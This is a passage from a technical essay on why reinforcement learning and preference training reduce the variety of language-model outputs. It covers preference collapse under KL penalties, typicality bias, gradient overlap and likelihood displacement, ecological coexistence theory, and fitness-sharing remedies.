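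| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct correct clusters | 3.36 | 1.45 | 2.35 | 1.97 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Token entropy | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 13.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% | 60.4% |

The larger model lost more than half its clusters. Its effective number of types, 1 divided by the sum of the types' squared shares, fell from about 2.1 to 1.2. The 7B model began at about 1.25, already close to the minimum of 1, so it could not fall much. Such counts normally rise with accuracy, but here the count fell while accuracy rose, so the concentration is unlikely to be a by-product of how many answers were correct.

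It is less certain that each cluster represents a distinct method of solution. Applying the same measure before and after training can show that correct responses have moved closer together, but not that a method has disappeared. If a base model formats its answers erratically, answers that use a single method may fall into several clusters, which would merge once training made the format consistent. DBSCAN may also put two methods into one cluster, because the shared prompt makes the embeddings more alike. The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by default processes only the first 256 word pieces of a text, a small part of a long chain of reasoning. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that clustering is a proxy for reasoning types, and report that their results hold under reasonable settings.

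Sixteen responses are also too few to tell a rare type from an extinct one. A method that the model uses in 2% of its answers is missing from 72% of groups of sixteen.

These figures are also consistent with both analyses. Rad and colleagues attribute the steady rise in the sum of squares to the winner-take-all process, but drift raises the expected sum of squares too. In the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues with the numbers 1 and 2, the original model's favourite usually won. A head start would explain this, but so would drift, because under drift a type's probability of winning equals its starting share.

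The design of the training makes pure drift less likely to be the main cause. Each problem came up only eight times, whereas drift needed thousands of steps in the simulation. Because the model's parameters are shared, training on other problems also affects general habits, such as preferring algebra. But each update averages over 4,096 responses to 256 problems, so random pushes mostly cancel, while a systematic push toward the more common method adds up.

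### Telling the causes apart

An experiment would also have to rule out hidden differences in fitness. A correct drawing and a correct piece of algebra both score 1, but if attempts at a drawing succeed 80% of the time and attempts at algebra 90%, algebra has the higher average reward. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations for groups of solutions cover this case. Under GRPO, the log-ratio of two strategies changes in proportion to the difference between their success rates. If a model can't learn to avoid failed drawings without also drawing less, drawing disappears by ordinary competitive exclusion, and a researcher who counts only clusters of correct solutions would see the loss of an apparently equal one.

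Repeated runs from controlled starting points could distinguish between the three explanations. Geodesic proposes part of such a test for language models. Researchers would fine-tune a model to show a trait that the reward ignores, such as referring to bugs in code as goblins. They would vary how often the trait appears at the start and compare that with how often it appears after reinforcement learning. The table extends the idea to algebra and drawings, assuming that only one explanation applies at a time and that training continues until only one method remains.

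| | Drift | Positive frequency dependence | Unequal success rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra's wins in 20 runs, starting from 60% | About 12 | Nearly all | Nearly all or nearly none |
| Algebra's wins in 20 runs, starting from 40% | About 8 | Few or none | Same as from 60% |
| Four times as many responses per group | Loss about a quarter as fast | Little change in speed | Little change in speed |

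The runs should differ only in their random seeds. Each run should count as one observation, even if it includes thousands of problems, because those problems all change the same parameters and so aren't independent trials. A program should identify the method, as in ModeBench, so that a change in formatting isn't counted as a change in strategy. Measuring each method's success rate before training would show whether the two methods started out equally good.

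## How a majority preference becomes almost the only output

Two correct solutions to a problem can earn exactly the same reward, but two answers to a question of taste or opinion almost never do, because people seldom divide evenly. Even if people prefer coffee to tea by only 60 to 40, training can make the model answer "coffee" almost every time.

Divisions like this are common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. In 56.8% of question-country pairs, no more than 60% of respondents chose the same answer.

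### One reward for people who disagree

Standard training pools the comparisons from all labelers and fits one reward to them. For coffee and tea, the gap in reward is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Suppose the reference model is neutral and recommends each drink half the time. In the best policy under a KL penalty, the ratio of tea to coffee is then

$$\frac{p_{\text{tea}}}{p_{\text{coffee}}} = e^{-(\ln 1.5)/\beta} = \left(\frac{40}{60}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

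At β = 1, the policy recommends tea 40% of the time, as often as people prefer it. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10 and tea's share falls to about 1.7%. At β = 0.05, the exponent is 20 and tea's share falls to about 0.03%, or one answer in 3,300.

The gap can also be larger than 0.41, because developers often ask several labelers about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. If five labelers drawn at random from this population vote on each pair, coffee wins the majority in about 68% of pairs, compared with 60% when one labeler decides. The reward gap rises to 0.77, and tea's share at β = 0.1 falls from 1.7% to 0.05%. Keeping every label should prevent this increase, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar gaps to pairs that divided the annotators and pairs that didn't, even after training on all the labels.

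### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. Their alternative is a preference-matching policy, which satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

Such a policy gives any two responses in the same ratio as people would choose them under the Bradley-Terry model, so it recommends coffee and tea 60 to 40. Xiao and colleagues want this only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste.

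Standard RLHF can miss this target even if the reward model reproduces people's preferences perfectly. In the optimal policy, the odds of coffee over tea are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, the second factor equals the target odds, but the result is still biased towards whichever drink the reference model favours. If the reference model recommends coffee 90% of the time, the odds are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, and tea gets 6.9%. If it recommends tea 90% of the time, tea gets 86%, although most people prefer coffee. A β below 1 adds a separate bias, which always favours the majority. More accurate preference data removes neither bias. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove the reference model's influence either.

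To see how strongly reference models favor one response over another, researchers generated two responses to each prompt. The reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, ten extra tokens make a response about 1,000 times less probable.

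However, that measurement compares single responses, not types. Each long recommendation of tea is improbable, but there are a great many of them. The reference model could therefore favor one drink over the other much less strongly than it favors one particular sentence over another.

### The preference-matching bonus

Xiao and colleagues looked for an objective whose best policy is preference matching. They added an unknown bonus R to the reward, one that depends only on the response's probability, and maximized

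$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must be the same for every response. Preference matching also requires r_i to equal log π_i plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}, \qquad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

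The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only constants to the objective, so they don't affect the best policy. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. The objective must therefore reward entropy with a weight of exactly 1 and contain no reference model.

The bonus makes each type limit itself strongly. When the policy recommends tea 1% of the time, tea's growth rate relative to coffee's is −0.41 + ln 99, or about 4.2. With a neutral reference model and a KL penalty at β = 0.1 instead of the bonus, that rate is only about 0.05.

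The plain version failed to produce natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was about 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. This is probably because the reference model had been keeping out meaningless strings. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token strings. Even if a good answer's reward were 20 points higher than each string's, the strings together would be about five times as probable as the answer.

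Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the bonus to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and kept an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. They trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on 112,000 training examples of human preferences. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses and measured the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the two and the reward model's preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. The new objective reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

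Matching preferences more closely did not make the outputs more varied. Their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT, possibly because the threshold concentrated the policy on responses above it. The experiments also divided the reward model's scores by β to get the preferences to match, and the OPT experiment used β = 0.1. With that β, a policy that recommends coffee 98% of the time counts as matching a 60 to 40 preference for coffee. Xiao and colleagues defend the division as a way to recalibrate an imperfect reward model, but the Llama result is the better test of the method because it used β = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

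### Separating the two parts of the penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyse the same problem using the theory of voting. If a fraction p of raters prefers one of two responses, the best policy under RLHF or DPO gives that response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

The reported range for typical values of β is 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, an 80 to 20 split in preferences becomes a split of about a million to one in the model's outputs.

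Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, uses the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It can be written as a cross-entropy, which is large when the policy produces text that is improbable under the reference model, minus the policy's own entropy. Standard training gives both parts the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, here called h:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + h\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

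where H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) the cross-entropy. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref^(β/h) p^(1/h). Setting h equal to β gives standard RLHF. Setting h to 1 restores the population's proportions, apart from a reference leaning that a small β makes weak. The table shows tea's share under the various objectives, calculated from these formulas.

| Objective | Neutral reference model | Reference model that recommends coffee 90% of the time |
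| --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 40% | 6.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Preference matching | 40% | 40% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, h = 0.2 | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, h = 1 | 40% | 35% |

People usually get more varied answers from a finished model by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next token. A long response then has many chances to include a nonsensical token. Increasing h instead flattens the distribution over whole responses, while the most probable response stays the most probable. Slocum and colleagues call the ratio h/β the global temperature.

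They tested a version of Soft Preference Learning that, like DPO, needs no separate reward model. For chat, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human comparisons and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and it beat every other sampling method they tried in six. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model often called her Dr. Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 varied the names but filled some stories with stray code and symbols. Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 2 varied the names with far fewer such errors.

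A second experiment tested whether variety helps with mathematics. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in the training data, UltraFeedback, so the results are evidence about preference training but not about human preferences. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning solved 58.3%, compared with 48.8% for DPO and 54.1% for DPO at a slightly raised temperature. On problems of medium difficulty, DPO solved 85.3% and Soft Preference Learning solved 81.1%. Soft Preference Learning's advantage on hard problems was less consistent when both methods used min-p sampling, which discards improbable tokens. DPO then did better on the hard problems in GSM8K, while Soft Preference Learning did better on those in MATH, a more difficult set.

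On multiple-choice tests, the models trained with more entropy were less overconfident and about as accurate. To measure the variety of opinions, Slocum and colleagues collected 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test and had a language model rate how much each response agreed with the statement. Doubling the global temperature produced more varied ratings than DPO did.

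These experiments show more variety, but they don't show that a model expresses opinions in the same proportions as its raters. Quality fell at the highest values of h, and the method worked best somewhere between h = β and h = 1. At a global temperature of 2 and β = 0.1, the formula still gives a 40% minority only 11.6% of the answers.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may explain part of the loss of quality. Raters disagree on about 37% of the comparisons in their chat dataset, and much of that disagreement may be error. If everyone wanted coffee but pressed the wrong button 40% of the time, a policy that always recommended coffee would be right, while one that matched the recorded preferences would reproduce the mistakes.

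### Two groups but one resource

Ecology can help explain what pooling does to a minority whose preferences really differ, though this reading is an inference and does not come from the papers above. If one species of finch eats only large seeds and another eats only small ones, each depletes its own food, so neither can exclude the other, even if large seeds are more plentiful.

Coffee drinkers and tea drinkers could support two types of response in the same way. Suppose coffee drinkers have 60 units of approval to give, tea drinkers have 40, and each group divides its units among the answers it likes. The fitness of each type is its share of the approval divided by its share of the answers, which is 0.6/p_coffee for coffee and 0.4/p_tea for tea. If tea falls to 1% of the answers, its fitness is 40 while coffee's is about 0.6, so tea recovers until it reaches 40%. Imitation also protects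 rare types this way.

Pooling the comparisons combines the two groups' preferences into a single average reward. Tea then gets no extra reward when the model has rarely offered it to the people who prefer it. Apart from the KL penalty, average reward is the only limiting factor, and a single limiting factor can sustain only one competitor, so the response with the highest average reward displaces the others.

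Recording a separate reward for each group is not enough, because adding the rewards with fixed weights produces a single reward again. Each group's reward must also fall as the group gets more of what it wants, or the groups must have separate policies. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points in a controlled setting by separating groups during reward learning.

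With three or more responses, the one with the highest reward may not be the most popular first choice. Slocum and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that reward learning from pooled preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people rank it above the others. Suppose 45 people prefer coffee, then water, then tea; 40 prefer tea, then water, then coffee; and 15 prefer water, then coffee, then tea. Water beats coffee by 55 to 45 and tea by 60 to 40, so it gets the highest reward. If labelers compare each pair equally often and the reference model is neutral, the best policy at β = 0.1 recommends water about 79% of the time, coffee about 20%, and tea, the first choice of 40 people, less than 1%.

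### An extra advantage for familiar text

The people who make the comparisons may also prefer familiar text for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

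plus noise, where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α measures the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

When two responses are equally useful, the more typical one then gains share relative to the reference model. Suppose people like coffee and tea equally, and the reference model recommends coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, each in one fixed wording. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the odds of coffee over tea rise from 9 to 81 and tea's share falls from 10% to 1.2%.

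To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the response that a base model found more probable also tended to be rated more helpful. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean in relative typicality to one above it raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

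These values can't be used in the formula above, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The estimate of bias may also be too high, because equally correct answers can differ in quality and the more typical one may be clearer.

Four other datasets gave weaker evidence. A base model assigned the preferred response a higher probability between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model. This test did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in one of the datasets. Overall, the evidence supports a preference for typical text, but how strong that preference is and how much it contributes to diversity collapse remain uncertain.

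Typicality bias looks like positive frequency dependence, because common responses gain from it. But the advantage depends on how common a response was under the reference model, which is frozen, so it does not grow as the response spreads through the policy. It is a fixed difference in fitness that a minority's favourite has to overcome in addition to its smaller following. (*Verbalized Sampling* takes its name from a proposed remedy, which is to ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities.)

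### Whether a model should sample opinions

Matching a population's preferences is not always desirable. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) give the example of a model that answers a question about the Earth's shape in proportion to public opinion, and so confidently says the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten. They argue that popularity isn't evidence, and that sampling hides disagreement even when every opinion is legitimate, because each user sees only one view. They prefer a single answer that reports the range of views and the evidence for them. They add that collapse may be optimal when the task is to predict the right response, because the most accurate policy always gives its best guess.

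The objection is right about questions of fact, which Xiao and colleagues exclude from preference matching. For other questions, it helps to distinguish three aims defined in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton-pluralistic model presents all reasonable views in one answer. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these aims as complementary and notes that a concentrated distribution can be appropriate when people strongly agree.

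Wagner and Abend prefer Overton-pluralistic answers, which suit someone who asks about a contested policy but suit other requests less well. Someone who wants a short story needs only one, and Wagner and Abend acknowledge that a list of alternatives with probabilities soon becomes too long for such outputs. A researcher who simulates survey respondents needs individual answers in realistic proportions.

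Reporting a range of views may also be easier for current models than sampling from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when several options should have been equally likely, models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls.

Pooled comparisons could favour balanced answers. An answer that mentions both coffee and tea can win, as water did, if coffee drinkers and tea drinkers both rank it second. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests that RLHF may have this effect to the extent that users prefer such answers, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses GRPO to train for them directly. Balanced answers keep the minority's view in the model's outputs even if no separate type of response expressing it survives. But a model that has learned to give balanced answers everywhere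 may be less able to make the full case for tea when a user asks for it.

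## How training on one response changes the others

In the equations so far, each kind of answer to each prompt has its own adjustable probability. A real language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update that makes it more likely to recommend coffee on one prompt also shifts its answers to other prompts. This could explain why answers to different prompts become alike even though they don't compete directly. Sharing parameters also makes the invasion test harder to apply.

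### Gradient overlap

The gradient of a response's log-probability lists how much that log-probability would rise with a small increase in each parameter. Training on a response moves the parameters along its gradient, by an amount proportional to its advantage. Another response gains if its own gradient points in a similar direction. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect of training on response y to prompt x as

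$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\, K, \qquad K = \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. K multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the products. Researchers call the full table of these overlaps the neural tangent kernel.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and recommends black coffee, cappuccino and tea equally often. Increasing the first parameter makes both coffee drinks more likely relative to tea, and increasing the second makes black coffee more likely relative to cappuccino.

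| Response | Gradient | Overlap with coffee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Cappuccino | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Tea | (−4, 0) | −8 |

If η times A is 0.02, one update that rewards coffee raises its probability by about 10%. Cappuccino's probability also rises, by about 6%, while tea's falls by about 16%. If each drink had its own parameter, cappuccino and tea would fall equally. Penalties spread in the same way. An equally strong penalty on cappuccino would lower coffee's probability by about 6%, even if nobody disliked coffee.

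Competition coefficients in ecology have a form similar to the gradient overlap. In a model that Cui and colleagues describe, the effect of species j on species i is a sum over resources. Each term multiplies how much species i relies on a resource by how much species j depletes it, with more weight on resources that are valuable, plentiful or slow to renew. In the gradient overlap, parameters take the place of resources. Two species that use the same resource harm each other, whereas two responses that depend on the same parameters both become more probable when training rewards either one. Both become less probable when training penalizes either one, so the interaction has no fixed sign.

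### Effects on other prompts

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, uses gradient overlap to explain lost variety. A model's last layer computes the next token's logits from a list of numbers called features. One part of the kernel depends only on how similar these features are in two contexts. Features were often similar even for different texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in a Pythia model and 0.66 in a Qwen model, where 1 means the same direction. When the similarity is positive, the effect of this part of the kernel is that rewarding a token in one context raises that token's logit most in the other context too. For example, rewarding one answer for opening with "Certainly" would make the model more likely to open other answers that way.

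Tomihari then trained the Pythia model with GRPO, using scores from a reward model, so the experiment is closer to preference training than most RLVR studies. The entropy of the first token fell throughout training, and sampled responses became more alike in meaning and style. These results fit the explanation but don't isolate the cause. GRPO's advantages average to zero within each group, so rewards and penalties partly cancel, and the theorem doesn't establish which effect is larger.

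Overlap may also be less widespread than the feature similarities suggest. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) finds that it is concentrated at positions that involve the same token and where the model is unsure. That analysis considers only the last layer, and updating this layer alone moved tokens in the same direction as a full update only about 70% of the time. Overlap between prompts can be negative. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that 13% of the kernel entries were negative in the base models it examined.

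The effect of overlaps depends on their pattern as well as their size. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning without an answer key. If a training step on one problem pushes all the others toward the same answer, the policy collapses. But if raising the probability of one answer also raises the probability of whichever answer is already most likely on each other problem, the overlap protects against collapse.

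Nguyen and colleagues tested whether training on some problems harms others in RLVR, using about 40,000 mathematics problems. They saved correct solutions from the base model and found that these increasingly lost probability as the model trained on other problems. First-attempt accuracy on four test sets rose, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. The fall in pass@256 is better evidence of lost methods, because a saved solution can lose probability when the model only changes how it words its answers. The models did not train on the test problems, so both the gain and the loss must have come through shared parameters.

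The Qwen2.5-Math models could initially reason in code or in ordinary language, but training displaced one of these styles. Ordinary language was at first more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on the Minerva test set. As training continued, ordinary language replaced code on Minerva too. The smaller Qwen model's first-attempt accuracy on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but its pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. The larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, although pass@256 rose slightly for a Llama model. Training on other problems could displace code on Minerva because a model uses the same parameters for different prompts.

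Rehearsal can limit such losses. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) added replays of past successful answers to GRPO. This raised final training rewards in all six mathematics and coding settings and preserved more of the models' ability to solve problems when given many attempts.

### When correct answers lose probability

GRPO can even lower the probability of the answers it rewards. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this on mathematics questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update to the original model and measured how the log-probabilities of the correct answers changed. Many barely rose, and a significant portion fell in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The gains were much larger when the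 researchers removed the penalties on wrong answers.

The wrong answers to the affected questions were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, so penalizing them also penalized steps they shared with the correct answers. Suppose a correct answer has the gradient (2, 1) and a wrong one has (3, 1). The overlap (dot product) between the two gradients is 7, while the correct answer's overlap with itself is 5 and the wrong answer's is 10. Rewarding the correct answer and penalizing the wrong one with equal strength therefore changes the correct answer's log-probability in proportion to 5 − 7 = −2 and the wrong answer's in proportion to 7 − 10 = −3. The correct answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one, but both lose probability to other responses.

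Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and they first noticed it in DPO, whose loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for the probabilities of both responses to approach zero. Several studies reviewed in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses, while *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of it to a few outlier tokens. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) adds that wrong answers do more damage when the model assigns them low probability, because their gradients are larger.

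Displacement could especially reduce the probability of answers that a minority favours. If raters reject a recommendation of tea because it is clumsily written, the penalty may also make well-written recommendations of tea less likely. The lost probability need not go to other minority answers, since Nguyen and colleagues note that penalties tend to increase the probability of the most likely response the most. No experiment described here tests this for human preferences.

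Penalties are still useful. Deng and colleagues found that removing them altogether lowered average performance by 1.3% in one Qwen model. Weakening them only on the tokens that most affected correct answers gave better results than ordinary GRPO.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports little interference between right and wrong answers, because their gradients were highly similar. Whether this contradicts the displacement results depends on whether those gradients include the advantages. If they do, rewards and penalties push the parameters in similar directions and conflict little. If they are gradients of log-probability alone, high similarity is the condition that causes displacement.

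### Invasion with shared parameters

Adding up the effects of all sampled responses gives the growth rate of response i to prompt x:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(i \mid x) = \sum_{x'} \sum_j \pi(j \mid x')\, A(x',j)\, K_{(x,i),(x',j)}$$

*Wrong the Same Way* uses a similar formula to separate the effects of a prompt's own responses from those of other prompts. Applying it to invasion is an inference. Suppose coffee dominates the answers to a prompt and tea is very rare. Tea's contribution is close to zero because the model almost never samples it. Coffee's contribution is also close to zero because its reward is almost equal to the average, which leaves it with almost no advantage. The remaining effect comes from other prompts.

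Under ordinary gradient steps, a rare answer's invasion growth rate therefore depends mainly on the rest of the training set. Training might reward tea on prompts about afternoon snacks, which would help tea recover on "Please suggest a drink". If training mostly rewards coffee on the other prompts, it could make tea even rarer. The two drinks' rewards on the original prompt are not enough to predict which will happen.

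*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct solutions before and after GRPO, and found that training almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones in each group. The paper measured individual solutions, however, so a method could have become more common even as one rare wording of it declined.

### More than two competitors

Ecologists have long tried to predict whole communities from experiments on pairs of species. One rule is that a species survives in a mixture if and only if it coexists in pairs with every other survivor. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* tested this rule on three bacterial species at several dilution rates, and it correctly predicted all but one outcome. But *Multi-Replicated Enrichment Communities as a Model System in Microbial Ecology* notes that the rule predicts less well as communities grow.

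Adding clover to the meadow of daisies and buttercups shows how the rule can fail. Suppose each species has an effect of 1 on itself, and buttercups and each of the other two have an effect of 0.6 on each other. Daisies and clover don't affect each other. Buttercups can invade daisies alone at a rate of 0.4b, and clover alone at the same rate. Each of those species can also invade buttercups, so all three pairs coexist. But when daisies and clover grow together, each at an abundance of 1, the buttercups' invasion growth rate is

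$$b\,(1 - 0.6 - 0.6) = -0.2\,b$$

Buttercups can coexist with either competitor alone but die out when both are present. An answer that resembles two common ones could disappear in the same way under an objective that penalizes similarity.

Studying species in pairs can also make coexistence look less likely than it is. *Plant-soil feedbacks promote coexistence and resilience in multi-species communities* describes three species that persist together because each beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though no two of them could coexist alone. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi, 2026) discusses laboratory communities in which 60% to 70% of pairs can't coexist in isolation. The paper's simulations reproduce such communities without rock-paper-scissors cycles, because a species can benefit when one competitor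 suppresses another.

When these indirect effects are strong enough, the direct effect of one species on another no longer predicts its net effect in the community. Small measurement errors can then make forecasts of coexistence wrong. In one set of simulations with errors of about 10% in the measured interactions, only about half of the sets of species that Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi predicted would coexist did so. In a more error-sensitive case, only 15% did. They also prove that if all interactions are symmetric, two species that exclude each other can't both persist in a stable community. This result doesn't carry over directly to preference optimization, because although gradient overlap is symmetric, a response's effect on another also depends on its probability and advantage.

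Testing each species against all the others together is better than testing pairs, but the others may not coexist without it, as Clark and colleagues point out. In *Permanence via invasion graphs*, Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022) therefore map every smaller community that can sustain itself and draw arrows for the changes that invasions could cause. If the arrows form no cycles and at least one missing species can invade each smaller community, all the species persist, subject to some technical conditions. The meadow fails this test because buttercups can't invade a community of daisies and clover. If there is a cycle, the sizes of the invasion growth rates matter as well as their signs.

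Five types of response to one prompt form up to 30 smaller combinations to check. Training a model to omit some types would also change the parameters that produce the others, and therefore how much those others overlap. Ecologists call a similar complication a higher-order interaction, which *Higher‐Order Interactions Can Promote Coexistence by Rewiring Intransitivities Into Competitive Networks* defines as a third species changing how two others interact.

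### Which predictions still hold

The formulas for the best policy still hold if the network can give each prompt its own probabilities, because they depend on the objective rather than the path of training. Plain expected reward still includes no bonus for rare answers, and a small β still magnifies differences in reward. If the network can't separate the prompts, its probabilities have to be a compromise between them, and an answer with the highest reward on a few prompts may lose probability to other answers even on those prompts.

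Predictions about the path of training are less certain. The proof by Rad and colleagues that the most common correct solution stays ahead assumes that types are independent. With shared parameters, drawing could be the most common solution to one problem and still lose to algebra, because algebra leads on most of the others. The prediction that a weak KL penalty barely helps rare types may also fail. In a simplified model of equally rewarded tokens, *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) finds that a small pull toward the reference model can undo a collapse if contexts share parameters, but that the pull is exponentially weak if each context has its own.

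Researchers therefore need to measure directly whether a rare type will recover, and the single-update experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests a method. They could start with a model in which the type is rare, collect a fair sample of the model's responses of that type, and make one ordinary update on a full batch of prompts. For a small update, the average change in the log-probabilities of those responses equals the change in the type's log-probability. Repeating this from the same starting point with different batches would estimate the invasion growth rate, including the effects of other prompts.

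## Rewarding rare responses

The most direct way for a developer to help a rare response type recover is to make its training reward rise as it becomes rarer. Ecologists call this effect negative frequency dependence, and the flower-eating insects in the meadow produced it.

### Fitness sharing

David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced the idea to genetic algorithms in 1987 under the name fitness sharing. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones more often and alters some of the copies at random. When a problem has several good solutions, the population tends to crowd around one of them. Fitness sharing divides each candidate's fitness by a weighted count of the candidates similar to it. Identical candidates count fully, and the weight falls as candidates differ more, reaching zero at a chosen distance.

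Suppose 100 candidates occupy two peaks, one of height 3 and one of height 2, and the candidates on each peak share its height equally. If 99 of them are on the higher peak, each receives 3/99, or about 0.03, while the one on the lower peak receives 2. The number on the lower peak therefore grows until all candidates receive the same amount, with 60 on the higher peak and 40 on the lower.

The same rule gives a response type in a policy the fitness r_i/p_i. Average fitness is then the sum of all the rewards, R, so in the replicator equation each type grows at the rate

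$$\frac{r_i}{p_i} - R, \qquad \text{which is zero when } p_i = \frac{r_i}{R}$$

If coffee earns a reward of 3 and tea earns 2, tea's growth rate at a share of 1% is 2/0.01 − 5 = 195 under fitness sharing, compared with about −1 under plain expected reward. Every type with a positive reward can invade, and the policy settles at shares proportional to reward. Apart from a constant factor, the growth rate under fitness sharing is the same as the growth rate under imitation, d_i/p_i − 1, with r_i/R replacing d_i, the type's share of the training data. Fitness sharing therefore makes a policy behave as if it were imitating a data set in which each type of answer appears in proportion to its reward.

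### Inverse probability scaling

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose amounts to fitness sharing for language models. They sample a group of responses, count how often each outcome appears, and replace the reward of outcome o with

$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\, \varepsilon)}$$

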